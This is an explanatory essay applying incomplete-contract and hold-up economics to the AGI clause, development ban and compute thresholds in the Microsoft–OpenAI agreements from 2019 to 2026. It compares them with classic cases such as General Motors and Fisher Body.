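# Can Private Contracts Limit Frontier AI Development? Incomplete Contracts, Hold-Up and Renegotiation

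## What a contractual limit on AI development is, and why contracts have gaps

Companies that build artificial intelligence sign contracts with the firms that finance them, supply their computers and sell their products. Some of these contracts contain a development limit, a term that restricts building AI or using it past some point. The best-documented limits come from the partnership that Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2019. They concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and in particular artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

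Suppose two companies agree that one of them will not build a certain product. When they sign, nobody knows whether the product is possible, and the right to build it might sell for $10 million. Ten years later, that right is worth $10 billion. The promise has not changed, but it may no longer restrain anyone, because the company bound by it has a very strong reason to get out and the other company could sell a release for a great deal of money.

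### Five kinds of limit

Development limits differ in what they restrict and in when they begin to bite. AI companies have adopted at least five kinds.

- A ban on building independently. Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI while it was OpenAI's partner, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the ban ran until 2030.
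- A compute threshold, which limits the amount of computation that may go into training a model. The same deal capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*.
- A cut-off of access at a trigger, the event that makes a contract term take effect. Under the "AGI clause", Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) follows the clause from 2019 to its end in April 2026 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.
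- A cap on investors' profit. OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors in its new for-profit arm to 100 times their stake and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent.
- A promise to stop, or to help a rival. In its 2018 charter OpenAI undertook to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first.

Unlike the other limits, the profit cap did not restrict what OpenAI could research or build. An investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If the cap worked, it did so by changing OpenAI's motives. In an essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI explained that the cap was meant to keep the company from being "incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risking the release of something catastrophically dangerous.

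The ban and the compute threshold restrict the work directly, and both constrained Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told Goldman and Kahn that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. A numerical threshold has the advantage of precision, but it becomes outdated. In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others, and kept compute thresholds only for models that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's intellectual property before anyone declared AGI. Microsoft (2025) described those thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. A cap that high restrains nobody at first, but it becomes tight if the parties leave it unchanged while the industry's models keep growing.

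### Contracts and company policies

Four of the five examples were contract terms, so the other party can sue over a breach and must agree to any amendment. The charter promise was the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite alone.

OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival that was close to reaching AGI first. It said it made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

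OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, who would estimate the rival's chances of success, or what assistance would involve. In effect, it promised to write a contract later with a partner it could not yet identify.

In 2019 OpenAI gave the charter some contractual backing. Every investor and employee in the for-profit arm signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". An investor who lost money because OpenAI had stopped competing with a rival would have had a weak complaint. The agreements protected OpenAI if it chose to keep its promise, but rivals and the public had not signed them and could not use them to make OpenAI keep it. When it announced the agreements, OpenAI also said it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

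On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement under the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The statement contains no promise to stop competing with anyone, and under its principle of "adaptability" OpenAI will update its positions as it learns and be open about when and why it does so. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to publish the statement, but the changes to its contract with Microsoft, which the two companies announced a day later, required the consent of both.

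A contract requiring one firm to stand down for a rival would also raise an antitrust problem, because the two would be competitors agreeing not to compete. On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports and have no internal documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs offer this as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. Antitrust law is usually more tolerant of limits between a supplier and its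 customer, or an investor and the firm it funds, than of limits between direct rivals. The charter was meant to prevent a race between such rivals.

### Why contracts leave things out

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts fall well short of this. In his Nobel lecture, Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 economics prize for his work on contracts, says they are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". The lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal.

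The plant and the mine sign a long-term contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to predict which will matter. Ten years later, the one that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn. The parties did not foresee this, so the contract has a gap. It does not mention ash, and the mine may therefore be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal.

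"AGI" in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement was a vague term, like "purity". When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison points out that a deal that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. The companies later adopted a definition based on profit, and then turned to a panel of experts.

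Gaps also come from the cost of drafting. "Contractibility Design", by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, models this effect, which Rinehart (2025) explains in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* If a contract grades performance on ten levels, the drafters need rules to distinguish 45 pairs of levels. With twenty levels, there are 190 pairs. The work grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, while each new level settles a smaller share of cases. Even a tiny drafting cost is then enough to make a vague contract the sensible choice, which is how deals worth billions come to rely on phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith". In the model, the cost of proving a breach afterwards has no such effect, however large it is, because the parties pay it only for the outcome that occurs.

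That result concerns facts that someone can prove at some expense. Other facts cannot be proved at all. Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a court or an arbitrator. The plant's managers may know what it costs the mine to dig cleaner coal, but if they cannot prove the figure to a judge, a price formula tied to it is of little use to them. Hart discusses a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that would use fines to make the parties reveal such facts truthfully, but says he knows of no contract that uses it.

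Parties who can choose their trigger tend to choose one that an accountant can certify. Hart cites a study of venture capital by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors often gain control of a start-up when its earnings or net worth fall below a stated figure. An accountant cannot determine from a balance sheet whether a machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

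### Dependence and bargaining power

When a contract leaves a decision open, somebody still has to make it. Hart and his co-author Sanford Grossman called the power to make such decisions the residual control right, and argued that owning an asset means holding this right over it. In the example, the owner of the mine decides which coal to dig.

To see what the right is worth, suppose that high-ash coal costs the plant an extra $12 a ton to burn, and that digging low-ash coal instead would cost the mine an extra $4. Switching saves $8 a ton overall, so both sides have good reason to agree to it. The mine will accept any supplement above $4. The plant will pay up to $12, because the nearest other supplier is far away and its coal would cost $20 a ton more. The mine can ask for $11 and probably get close to it.

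A party's outside option is what it would get if negotiations failed. The plant has a poor one because it was built beside this particular mine. Building there was a relationship-specific investment, meaning one worth much less outside the relationship it was made for. Hold-up means using the other side's dependence in this way to extract better terms after it has invested. If the plant stood midway between several mines and could buy low-ash coal from another of them for $5 a ton more, this mine could charge no more than $5 a ton for the switch. Hart's theory assumes that the plant's owners foresee this before they build, and that they may choose the midway site for fear of hold-up, even though every ton then costs more to transport.

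They could also buy the mine, then order the cleaner coal and bear the $4 themselves. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would have less reason to look for cheaper ways of digging, because the new owners could take part of the gain from any improvement. Hart concludes that the best allocation of control rights depends on whose investment matters more.

A company that builds its products on a partner's AI models, under a contract that forbids it to build its own, depends on that partner much as a power plant built next to a coal mine depends on the mine, because the ban leaves it with poor alternatives. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had spent the past year or so on a "self-sufficiency effort" while also seeking to prolong its access to OpenAI's models, as one would expect of a dependent buyer. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, because it trained and served its models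 on Microsoft's computers, and until October 2025 Microsoft had a right of first refusal to supply its computing capacity.

### Changing a contract by consent

The parties to almost any contract, including the plant and the mine, can renegotiate whenever they all want to. A clause that forbids amendment does little to prevent this, because the parties can agree to cancel it. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated in October 2025 and again in April 2026, when Microsoft said that "the rapid pace of innovation" required the partnership to keep evolving.

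In the case of the two companies and the $10 billion product, suppose the company holding the promise would lose $2 billion if the other began to build. Any payment between $2 billion and $10 billion would then leave both better off without the limit, and they could remove it by signing an amendment, with no breach or lawsuit. If the holder would instead lose $15 billion in business, the other company would not be willing to pay enough, and the limit would stay. A rise in the value of the technology therefore does not remove a limit by itself. Whether the limit survives depends on whether it costs one party more than it is worth to the other, and neither party has to consider what it is worth to anyone else.

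Nearly every dispute about development limits comes back to this power to renegotiate, and there are four main views on whether a limit can survive it. The first is that erosion is built in, because a limit that becomes expensive enough gives both signatories a reason to trade it away. The second is that limits erode because they are poorly designed, and that provable triggers, independent judges or an outsider with a veto could make them last. The third is that people who write a limit with little knowledge should revise it as they learn, so most renegotiation is healthy adjustment. The fourth is that limits on AI fail to protect the public because the public is not a party to the contract and cannot refuse when the parties decide to drop them.

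## How the Microsoft–OpenAI limits were written, rewritten and removed, 2019 to 2026

Much of what outsiders know about the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory into a business. Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then the 2019 contract had become a trial exhibit, along with years of emails, memos and text messages. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also summarised the main contracts of 2019 to 2023 in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*, and neither side disputed the facts in that summary. The emails and memos are less balanced, since Musk's lawyers filed many of them to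 support his case. For the terms agreed from October 2025 onwards, the main evidence is a few short announcements by the companies.

### What each side wanted in 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2017 its founders believed that AGI would take far more money than donors would give. Microsoft had the money but was reluctant to provide it. OpenAI had moved its research onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, in late 2016, and in 2017 it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost. According to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in early 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips on which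 AI models run.

Google's progress changed Scott's mind. In June 2019, after studying how far Microsoft lagged in training large models, he told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried". Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella and Scott preferred to back OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure revenue than from any share of OpenAI's profits.

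OpenAI needed an investor more than Microsoft needed OpenAI. Scott testified at trial that he had learned over dinner that OpenAI was raising a $500 million round, GeekWire reported. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

### The 2019 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed an investment agreement and a "Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement" in July 2019. Microsoft received a right to up to $20 billion of OpenAI's profits and agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. It also became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing, which limited where OpenAI could run its models. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to commercialise one of those models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make it open source.

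Under the 36-page contract, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's future models if OpenAI's board had declared that AGI had arrived. *The Verge* published the contract's definition of AGI during the trial, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition came almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter, with "a system" replacing "systems". The board might have found this definition hard to apply.

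In Hart's terms, that power was close to a residual control right. The contract left the meaning of "most economically valuable work" open and let OpenAI, which would gain from a declaration, decide what it meant. A large company would not normally accept such a term, but The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. If AGI would never arrive, Microsoft gave up nothing by agreeing. The provision also let OpenAI tell its staff and donors that the most powerful technology would stay out of a commercial partner's hands.

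The origins of the ban on Microsoft building AGI independently, and of the cap on the size of its models, are less certain. The public learned of both mainly from press reports and from Suleyman's interview with Goldman and Kahn after the ban had ended. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling describes the 2019 agreement and its two amendments but mentions neither limit, so it does not settle when Microsoft accepted them. Both limits protected OpenAI from competition by Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that OpenAI trained on. Without some restriction, Microsoft could have used the technology and the computers to become OpenAI's strongest rival.

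In 2019 Microsoft also secured a veto over major corporate decisions, a right unrelated to AGI. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June of that year, certain "Major Decisions" would need approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money in the for-profit arm. These decisions included any change to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so it could block a major decision alone. That share implies that all other investors together had contributed less than $200 million. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and never asked for control of the research. The veto attracted little notice until 2025.

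### The investments of 2021 and 2023

Microsoft invested twice more on a large scale in the next four years. The companies amended the development agreement each time.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Ceiling on its return | Development agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Supercomputer; exclusive cloud supply; one-year exclusive licence to one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing; wider rights to commercialise the technology |
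| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | More supercomputing; wider intellectual property rights |

OpenAI was the more anxious party in 2021. In October 2020 Altman had written to Musk that without many billions of dollars "there's no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory, and that Microsoft still seemed the source that demanded the least compromise. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) includes the message. Altman also stressed that OpenAI remained free to release its own work, even though Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. In February 2021, as the next investment came up for negotiation, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". Neither company disclosed the investment until 2023.

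By 2022 Microsoft was setting conditions for continued investment. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had described a $100 million revenue target as important for securing that investment. OpenAI responded by hiring more salespeople and building a business for corporate customers.

But Microsoft was becoming dependent too. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that it must not become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI. Microsoft gave scarce computing capacity to OpenAI, a decision Nadella called a "one-way door", and accepted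 that its own AI teams would have too little.

Microsoft's relationship-specific investment was unusual. Microsoft could have rented the machines to other customers, but it could not recover the time its own researchers lost. As it relied more on OpenAI's models for products such as its Copilot assistants, an AGI declaration would have hurt it more, and the clause that had been harmless in 2019 became a serious risk.

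In 2023 the companies reportedly changed the test for AGI, agreeing to treat it as achieved once OpenAI had a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) attributes this to documents leaked to The Information. The figure rests on that leak, because neither the ruling's account of the 2023 amendment nor the companies' later announcements mention it.

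Microsoft's three ceilings add up to $92 billion, the return it targeted in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The $100 billion trigger would have kept Microsoft's access in place until OpenAI's technology could earn roughly what Microsoft was entitled to take out. This is an inference from the sums, but if it is right, the test had less to do with human abilities than with whether Microsoft would get its money back before losing access.

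The limit stayed in the contract after the 2023 negotiation, but an AI system could have outperformed people at most jobs without triggering it, as long as OpenAI could not show that the system would earn enough.

### Microsoft and the board that would declare AGI

Microsoft also had influence over the AGI clause through the people who would apply it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did.

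Within a day or so Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and everyone who wanted to follow him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring the team at about $25 billion, enough to match the pay and shares that employees would leave behind. He said in a deposition that the plan was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than losing the staff to competitors. Microsoft now had an outside option, because if its relationship with OpenAI broke down, it could buy most of what made OpenAI valuable by hiring the people.

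Altman returned within five days, with a new board. While the parties were choosing its members, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about candidates. Nadella turned down one person, and Scott answered another name with "Strong strong no". GeekWire calls this a "shadow veto", but it did not always work. Smith thought it "too risky" to let the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers decide Altman's future, and Summers joined the board anyway.

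The new board inherited the power to declare AGI. Microsoft had no contractual say in choosing the directors, but its executives had commented on individual candidates. The messages contain no sign that anyone had the AGI clause in mind. Still, the directors had just seen Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, prepare to hire the whole staff, and they would have had reason to hesitate before making a declaration that ended Microsoft's rights.

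### OpenAI needs Microsoft's consent

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn unlimited profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Japanese investment group SoftBank was leading a new financing round, and the money depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

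OpenAI could not complete the conversion without Microsoft's consent. Michael Wetter, who works on acquisitions and investments at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft's approval right over "Major Decisions" covered the conversion. He also insisted, correctly, that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, but Microsoft did not need board votes to block the conversion. If it refused consent, OpenAI would lose SoftBank's money.

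OpenAI also had leverage. Its revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and it had begun to buy computing from several suppliers, which made Azure less essential. Under the existing terms, its board could still declare AGI, and Microsoft's licence ran only through 2030 even without a declaration. Each company held a right it could use to do the other great damage, and the 2025 negotiations were largely about what each would get for giving up its right.

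The two sides began far apart on OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued the company at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft was exchanging its capped right to profits for shares, so a lower valuation would give it a larger stake. If that right were worth $50 billion, for example, it would convert into a third of the company at a valuation of $150 billion, but 14% at $353 billion.

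On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a nonbinding memorandum that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and gave them 45 days to settle the details. New investors' money reduced the stake to about 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October, when OpenAI's implied valuation was $500 billion and Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in all, including $750 million in late 2024, so the shares were worth nearly ten times what it had paid. The old ceilings would have let Microsoft collect about $104 billion from the three main investments, and only out of profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

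### The October 2025 terms

The agreement also rewrote nearly every limit. Microsoft and OpenAI announced the new terms together without saying which concessions were traded for which, but the direction of each change is clear.

Microsoft obtained both longer access to OpenAI's models and the freedom to build its own, a combination Suleyman had said it was seeking. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models created after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. The ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI independently ended about five years early, if the reported expiry date of 2030 was correct. An expert panel would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

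OpenAI obtained Microsoft's consent to its restructuring and considerably more commercial freedom. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, sell to American national security customers through any cloud, and keep its planned consumer hardware outside Microsoft's rights. It could also release "open weight" models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. This implies that the earlier terms had restricted such releases, although the announcement includes neither the criteria nor the old rule.

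Six days after closing the deal, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, the cloud business of Microsoft's main competitor.

Less would have depended on the panel's decision than on the old board's. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, outside developers would no longer have to reach OpenAI's models through Azure, and OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's "research" property, meaning the confidential methods behind its models and any models meant only for internal use or research, though that right would lapse after 2030 in any case. But the companies excluded from the research category the design of the models, their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the code for running and adapting them, so Microsoft would keep access to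 the finished models.

The compute thresholds were the only remaining limit on Microsoft's own research, and they applied only to models built with OpenAI's intellectual property. The announcement did not include the threshold numbers or describe how OpenAI would check whether a Microsoft model used its methods. Such use would be hard to prove because Microsoft's engineers had worked with OpenAI's code for years.

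After October 2025, the AGI clause mostly concerned money. Under the 2019 terms, a declaration of AGI would have stopped Microsoft from using the most powerful models. Under the later terms, it would have ended some payments and privileges, but Microsoft could have kept using the models for another seven years.

### Two announcements in 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the news did not change their October terms (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the system answers each request without any memory of earlier ones. Stateless requests that arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure.

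In the statement, the companies also said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, "remains the same". They did not repeat the definition, so readers could not tell whether it was the charter's wording, the $100 billion test or something else. The assurance shows that a definition was still in force at the end of February and that the companies thought this worth telling investors.

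On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud, though they would appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

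OpenAI had been pushing against exclusivity since it began working with Amazon, and the April terms ended it. They also capped what OpenAI would owe. In return, Microsoft got payments that no longer depended on whether OpenAI built AGI. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a financial reason to contest the declaration. The April terms removed both incentives.

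Neither company announced that the AGI clause had ended. Willison infers it from the phrase about technology progress, and *The Verge* read the announcement the same way. The inference is strong because a declaration of AGI would change almost nothing under the published terms. Exclusivity has ended, the payments have a fixed end date, and the licence to models and products has covered post-AGI models since October.

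The April announcement does not mention two of the October provisions, Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods and the compute thresholds. The research right matters less because it would have lasted through 2030 at most. The thresholds applied only until somebody declared AGI. If the companies removed the AGI definition and the panel but kept the thresholds, the limit no longer has an end date. If they also dropped the thresholds, no contractual restriction remains on the size of Microsoft's models. The announcement is consistent with either, so it does not establish whether the thresholds still bind Microsoft.

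There is weak evidence of a later revision. On 28 July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But the change it describes is Microsoft giving up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, which the companies had already announced in April. The article is more likely a late account of that amendment than evidence of a new one.

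### Microsoft builds its own models

By early June 2026, Microsoft already had its own frontier models, which it linked to Build, its annual developer conference. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) connects these models to the rewritten contract, which left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI.

Those models came about seven months after the ban ended, a short time to assemble the researchers, data and computers for a frontier model from nothing. Microsoft had probably done much of the preparation during its self-sufficiency effort, while the ban and the size cap were still in force. Neither limit stopped it from hiring staff, buying chips or training smaller models. Each of those steps made the limits less useful to OpenAI and left Microsoft better able to cope if OpenAI refused to lift them.

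In 2019 Gates urged Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella chose to rely on OpenAI. By 2026 Microsoft was developing models to compete with OpenAI's while remaining one of OpenAI's major shareholders, with a licence to sell OpenAI's models until the end of 2032.

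## The case that erosion is built in

On the structural view, the Microsoft–OpenAI limits would have eroded in much the same way even if two careful companies with excellent lawyers had avoided particular mistakes, such as a vague definition of AGI or a veto that OpenAI should never have granted. A limit gives one company something that the other wants, and once the other wants it badly enough, the two will trade.

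The economics behind this view comes mostly from work published between 1978 and 1990 on ordinary supply contracts, with examples such as printing presses, car bodies, coal mines and a luxury yacht. Applying its results to a ban on building AGI is an analogy, and it works only if AI companies bargain over such a ban much as mine owners bargain over coal.

### Exposure after signing

*The holdup game* (2020), a chapter on the history of the idea, traces the modern use of "hold up" to the economist Victor Goldberg, who wrote in 1976 about a firm deciding where to put its plants. The firm can choose among suppliers before it builds but is largely stuck with one afterwards. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Klein, Crawford and Alchian worked out how much money a party in this position stands to lose.

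Klein and colleagues give the example of a printing press that its owner installs for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the machine itself, spread over its life, costs $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher in the area would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can announce that he will now pay only a little more than $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept. They call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that a partner can take without the owner switching to another customer or use. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press, which would then earn $1,000 a day after running costs, so the first publisher could take $3,000 a day.

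The owner can also exploit the publisher's dependence. A newspaper cannot skip a day, so the owner might report a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more money. The publisher would find such a claim hard to disprove.

A good contract does not remove the danger of hold-up. Klein and colleagues point out that it would be illegal for the owner of a newspaper's printing press to pull it out, but the threat works anyway because the newspaper would suffer heavy losses before a court could help. They cite Westinghouse, an engineering company that cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, no court had ruled, and the customers who had settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts promised.

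Firms therefore rely less on courts than on the prospect of future business. A supplier will keep a promise if it expects to earn more from the customer in later years than it could gain now by breaking it. The more it could gain by breaking the promise, the more future profit it takes to keep the supplier honest. This also fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end, because at that point there is no future business to lose. The 2019 AGI clause wrote such an end point into the contract. A declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to new models when they were worth most, and with it much of Microsoft's reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

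Klein and colleagues expected ownership to replace contracts as the sums at risk grew, because drafting and policing a contract becomes more expensive as the stakes rise, while running a business in-house does not. Oliver Williamson developed a similar explanation of why firms buy their suppliers. According to Hart, he put more weight on the waste from haggling once two firms depend on each other. Both accounts predict that a dependent buyer will try to make the product itself. Microsoft's move into building its own frontier models fits that prediction, although a company with its resources might have built them anyway.

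### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example in this literature is a 1919 contract between General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. The car industry was moving from open, largely wooden bodies, which workers built one at a time, to closed metal ones, which needed specialised stamping machines. GM promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, because Fisher would have been unwise to invest in machines for GM's designs if GM could then threaten to buy elsewhere.

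The promise protected Fisher but exposed GM, which could no longer switch suppliers if Fisher raised its price. To guard against this, the two companies set the price at cost plus 17.6%, barred Fisher from charging GM more than it charged other car makers or more than the market average, and agreed to send price disputes to arbitration.

Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, and by 1924 they accounted for more than 65% of GM's cars. According to Klein and colleagues, the margin meant to cover the cost of Fisher's machinery became too generous because Fisher was now producing far more bodies from each dollar of machinery. Fisher also refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM found the arrangement intolerable and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926.

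A cost-plus price also rewards waste. With a 17.6% markup, Fisher would earn $17.60 on a body that cost $100 to make and $21.12 on one that cost $120. In the version economists came to repeat, Fisher exploited this by keeping its plants far from GM's and using inefficient methods.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, called that tale "factually incorrect". Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, had described the Fisher Body analysis as an extension of Coase's 1937 article, which founded the economics of the firm. Coase pointed out that GM already owned 60% of Fisher and in 1926 bought only the remaining 40%. According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), he charged in a later article that the hold-up "never happened", because Fisher had neither misplaced its plants nor adopted inefficient methods. He also criticised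 economists for relying on theory without checking the facts.

Other historians of the deal partly supported him. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies' dealings before the merger showed trust rather than opportunism. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, concluded from the company's records that GM had first invested in Fisher to get the Fisher brothers' skills, and bought the rest largely because it feared the brothers would leave.

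In *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), Benjamin Klein concedes that every new plant Fisher built between 1922 and 1924 stood beside a GM assembly plant, but he still defends his hold-up account by distinguishing the threat from the hold-up. Fisher could show reluctance to build the plants, use that reluctance to negotiate, and then build them where GM wanted. Peter Klein, an economist with the same surname, quotes him in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007) as saying that newer evidence shows how Fisher accomplished its hold-up in 1922.

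Coase was right about the plants. His point about the 60% stake is less decisive than it seems, because Klein and colleagues had mentioned the stake in 1978 and argued that the Fisher brothers kept complete control anyway. Whether Fisher extracted better terms in 1922 remains in dispute. If Klein's defence is right, hold-up is also harder to detect, since a victim who pays up gets the plants in the right place and only the revised terms remain as evidence. Outsiders face the same problem with Microsoft and OpenAI. They can read some of the new terms but cannot tell whether either side got them by threatening the other.

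Freeland's version resembles an AI company more closely than the textbook one does, because an AI company can own its computers and model weights and still depend on people who can resign. General Motors owned all of Fisher's shares, but that did not bind the brothers to stay. In 1934, eight years after the merger, William du Pont described a threat by the brothers to leave together as "almost a hold up", a remark that *The holdup game* takes from Freeland's research. OpenAI faced a similar risk of mass departure in November 2023, when Microsoft prepared to hire its whole staff.

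### Why dependence discourages investment

Klein and colleagues explained why a dependent party might lose money. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, modeled how that party acts when it anticipates the loss. In their model, two managers sign a contract and then each invests in the relationship. Later, circumstances that nobody could have described in advance become clear, and the owner of each asset decides whatever the contract left open.

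Grossman and Hart assume that both managers can see what is at stake and that bargaining costs nothing. The managers therefore always reach the deal with the greatest joint value, whoever owns the assets, and split the gain from the deal equally. Ownership only changes how much each would have had without a deal, and so how much each takes home. A manager who expects to take home less will invest less at the start.

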